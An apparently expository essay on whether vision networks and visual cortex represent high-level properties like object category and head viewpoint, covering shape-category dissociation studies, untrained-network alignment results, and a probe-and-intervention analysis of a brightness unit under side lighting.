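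Texforms also carry some information about categories, even when people can't recognise them. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* cites experiments in which people could tell animals from objects, and big things from small ones, better than chance when only low- and mid-level features remained. Someone who can't identify a texform as a cat may still see something animal-like in it. The response in the scanner could then reflect animacy inferred from texture and curvature, rather than just those features themselves.

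Curvature and texture are generic in the sense used above, since they apply to any picture, but they aren't low-level in the way that mean luminance is. The mirror-symmetric units in AlexNet raise the same issue, since they may respond to something like the profile of a nose. Though distinct from head direction, a nose's profile is much more closely related to it than the brightness of half the picture is, and a network could well use the profile to work out head direction.

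### Crossing shape with category

Researchers can separate two properties that share variance by choosing pictures in which they are uncorrelated. In *Dissociations and associations between shape and category representations*, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) chose 54 pictures so that each of six categories (minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports articles and tools) contained one object of each of nine shapes. A round animal, for example, had a round counterpart in every other category. Sixteen people arranged the pictures by similarity of shape and by similarity of meaning, and the two sets of judgments were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.01).

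Bracci and Op de Beeck then scanned 14 other people and compared representational dissimilarity matrices from 15 brain regions with these judgments:

| What the region's distances matched | Regions |
|---|---|
| Shape only | Two early visual areas and three scene areas |
| Shape and category | Six areas of the occipitotemporal cortex and one parietal area |
| Category only | Two parietal areas and one prefrontal area |

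Regions further forward in the brain tended to show a stronger preference for category relative to shape (a correlation of 0.76). Since shape could not predict category in these pictures, it can't explain the category effects. This is a much stronger result than finding category effects in pictures where shape and category are correlated.

The kind of shape information also changed from back to front. Regions further back better matched the overlap between silhouettes. Regions further forward better matched the shapes that people perceived, grouping long objects together whether they were upright or horizontal. The more closely a region matched perceived shape rather than silhouettes, the more category information it tended to carry (r = 0.74 across 12 regions). Bracci and Op de Beeck suggest that the need to categorise objects may help explain why the brain develops these shape features.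 The correlation can't establish this, but their explanation is a reasonable alternative to treating shape as simply a confound to remove.

The design controls for shape but not for other visual properties. Nine animals of different shapes might still share fur, skin or curved markings, and the texforms show that texture and coarse form can explain much of an apparently high-level representation. Bracci and Op de Beeck reply that objects with such different shapes also differ greatly in other visual properties, so no other property is likely to be consistent enough to explain the result. Their argument is plausible, but they don't support it with a measurement.

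Further experiments weaken the visual explanation. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016) matched animate and inanimate objects closely for shape and low-level features, and still found regions that responded more strongly to one or the other. Bracci and colleagues also describe an experiment from their laboratory in which people blind from birth heard sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and other objects. Classifiers trained on the resulting activity in the ventral pathway, which image statistics can't have produced, could identify the categories of pictures that sighted people were viewing.

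Some of this structure appears early in life. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) controlled statistically for four perceptual features and found that the match with a model of animacy rose from 0.20 at two months of age to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. As in the other experiments, features that were not controlled for could explain some of the remaining match.

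For viewpoint, the equivalent design is to render heads in every view under different lighting. However, a network may rely on brightness in ordinary pictures precisely because brightness usually correlates with viewpoint, and testing it on pictures without that correlation will not show how much it normally relies on brightness.

Finding visual features in a region doesn't rule out a category code there. Bracci and colleagues cite monkey recordings by Hong and colleagues, in which classifiers decoded both category and simpler properties, including an object's perimeter and aspect ratio, better from IT cortex than from the earlier area V4.

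### What untrained networks add

An untrained network is a demanding generic model to compare against. It has learned nothing, but its layers can respond to much more than brightness because each one filters, thresholds and pools the previous layer's output.

*Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, 2025) tested how well dozens of wide networks with random weights predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and people. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some convolutional networks came close to classic pretrained ones. The successful designs reduced spatial detail from layer to layer while increasing the number of features. Prediction got worse when the researchers removed the step that sets negative activations to zero, and when they shuffled the pixels. So the result depends on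 combining neighbouring parts of an image in a nonlinear way, and doesn't come from having a lot of random numbers to fit.

Good prediction of cortical responses is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what the cortex has learned. Even when the network's weights are random, the experimenter still fits a linear map from its features to the recorded responses. With enough varied features, this map can pick out combinations that no single unit responds to. If an untrained network predicts a viewpoint-tuned neuron, this shows that a linear readout of its features can imitate the neuron, but not that the network has an organised code for viewpoint.

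Comparing distances avoids most of that fitting, but untrained networks can do well on this measure too. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared a network that classified 75% of its test images correctly with an untrained one that performed at chance (10%). The untrained network matched human V1 better, and did so in all five runs after the study controlled for differences in how the networks normalise their activations. But its correlation with V1 was only 0.053, so neither network was a good model. For human IT cortex, the study couldn't distinguish the trained from the untrained networks.

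*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find architectures that match the brain even when their weights are random. The resulting networks beat pretrained classifiers on both regression and representational similarity analysis. I would rely less on this comparison because using brain data to choose the architecture is a form of learning, even though the weights stay random.

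Other results suggest that training matters. Storrs and colleagues found that trained networks explained considerably more of the variance in human IT cortex than untrained copies did. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) identified dimensions that recur across 162 vision models and mostly describe high-level properties of objects. Models with more of these shared dimensions better predicted recordings from monkey IT cortex (r = 0.74). This correlation could have other causes, but we would expect it if learned content matters in later areas.

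Whether learning contributed to a viewpoint result and whether that result is low-level are separate questions. A trained network may have learned to rely on brightness, and an untrained one can contain some mirror-symmetric units.

### Information, use and error

These comparisons don't settle what it would take for a layer to represent viewpoint, and researchers disagree about what "represent" means. *What are we talking about?*, an article on the concept of representation, describes meanings that range from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a model of the world that works without any stimulus. The first meaning would count the brightness of half a photograph as a representation of viewpoint, while the last might exclude every image encoder.

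Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a more useful standard. It concerns language models, but it carries over easily to vision networks. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
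- *Misrepresentation*: it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to get the property wrong.

Ritchie and colleagues' definition already included something like the first two. The third comes from a long-standing puzzle about information. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske used "carrying information" in a sense that implies truth. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing were only carrying information in this sense, a representation could never be wrong, but maps and beliefs can be.

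Harding follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* connects representation with explaining behaviour. Correct representations should help explain why a system succeeds, and incorrect ones why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not include misrepresentation as a separate criterion, because it argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes. I think it is useful for viewpoint, because it separates a network that misrepresents viewpoint from one that doesn't represent viewpoint at all.

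Harding's criteria are also relative to a task. A network might use viewpoint when estimating a head's pose and ignore it when naming the person, so the claim that a network uses viewpoint is incomplete unless we specify the task.

### A front view lit from the left

Suppose a probe reads head direction correctly from a layer on ordinary photographs, but outputs "left profile" for a face looking straight ahead with a lamp on the left of the picture. The error could mean that the layer misrepresents the head's direction or that the probe misreads the layer.

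Take the simplest case, in which the layer contains one relevant unit, whose activation is

b = v + l

Here v is 1 for a left profile, 0 for a front view and −1 for a right profile, and l is 1 for a lamp on the left, 0 for even lighting and −1 for a lamp on the right. If all the training photographs have even lighting, then b = v and the probe learns v̂ = b. For a front view with the lamp on the left, b is 1, so the probe outputs "left profile".

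The experimenter can now fit a new probe on heads where v and l vary independently. If the layer's only information about v is b, the best linear prediction is b/2, and R² falls from 1 to 0.5. If the layer also has a unit that tracks the contour of the nose regardless of lighting, the new probe can use that unit and R² stays at 1. In that case, the error was in the first probe, because brightness and the nose contour predicted v equally well in its training data and fitting did not favor the contour.

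Refitting the probe tests only information. For use, the experimenter needs a network with further outputs, say an estimate of head pose and an estimate of where the light comes from. The experimenter can then replace the activation of b with its value for the same face under even lighting, and see what changes:

| What happens | What it suggests about b |
|---|---|
| The pose estimate is "left profile", and replacing b corrects it to "front" | b represents head direction for this task, and here it misrepresents it |
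| The pose estimate is "front" throughout, and replacing b changes the lighting estimate from "left" to "even" | b is part of a representation of lighting, and the probe gave it the wrong name |
| Both estimates change | The network uses b for both, and the experiment can't assign it a single meaning |
| Neither estimate changes | b carries information that these tasks don't use, or the network has other copies of it |

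In the first row, the low-level explanation is completely correct. The unit responds only to the difference in brightness between two halves of a picture. But the network uses that response to estimate head direction, which explains both why it does well on ordinary photographs and why it fails here. The unit is a crude representation of head direction. A lamp can easily cause errors, but that doesn't disqualify the unit, since people also misjudge shapes under unusual lighting.

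So it is too strict to define representing viewpoint as the lamp example at the outset suggested, by requiring that activity follow viewpoint when brightness is fixed. That requirement is still a good test of whether a layer represents viewpoint robustly. The brightness of half a photograph fails to represent viewpoint for a different reason, because nothing in the photograph uses that brightness.

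The first row raises a well-known difficulty that philosophers call the disjunction problem. One could insist that b was never wrong, because it represents "left profile or front view lit from the left", which is true in both cases. Shea's answer, roughly, is to look at which correlation explains how the system came to perform its task successfully. If training rewarded correct pose estimates, it kept b because b usually correlates with head direction, and b's occasional response to the lamp contributed nothing. Head direction is therefore the better candidate for what b represents.

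It is less clear whether a low-level explanation counts against a high-level representation in encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, because they weren't trained to estimate viewpoint. An experimenter can train a pose estimator on an encoder's features, but then the estimator uses the viewpoint information, as any probe would, and the encoder itself may not. Reconstruction networks such as VGGT avoid this problem because they estimate the camera's pose themselves. One could light the scene from the side in just one of the input images and check whether the estimated pose changes. If it did, copying in activations from an evenly lit run, layer by layer, would show where the error enters and whether correcting it there restores the original estimate.
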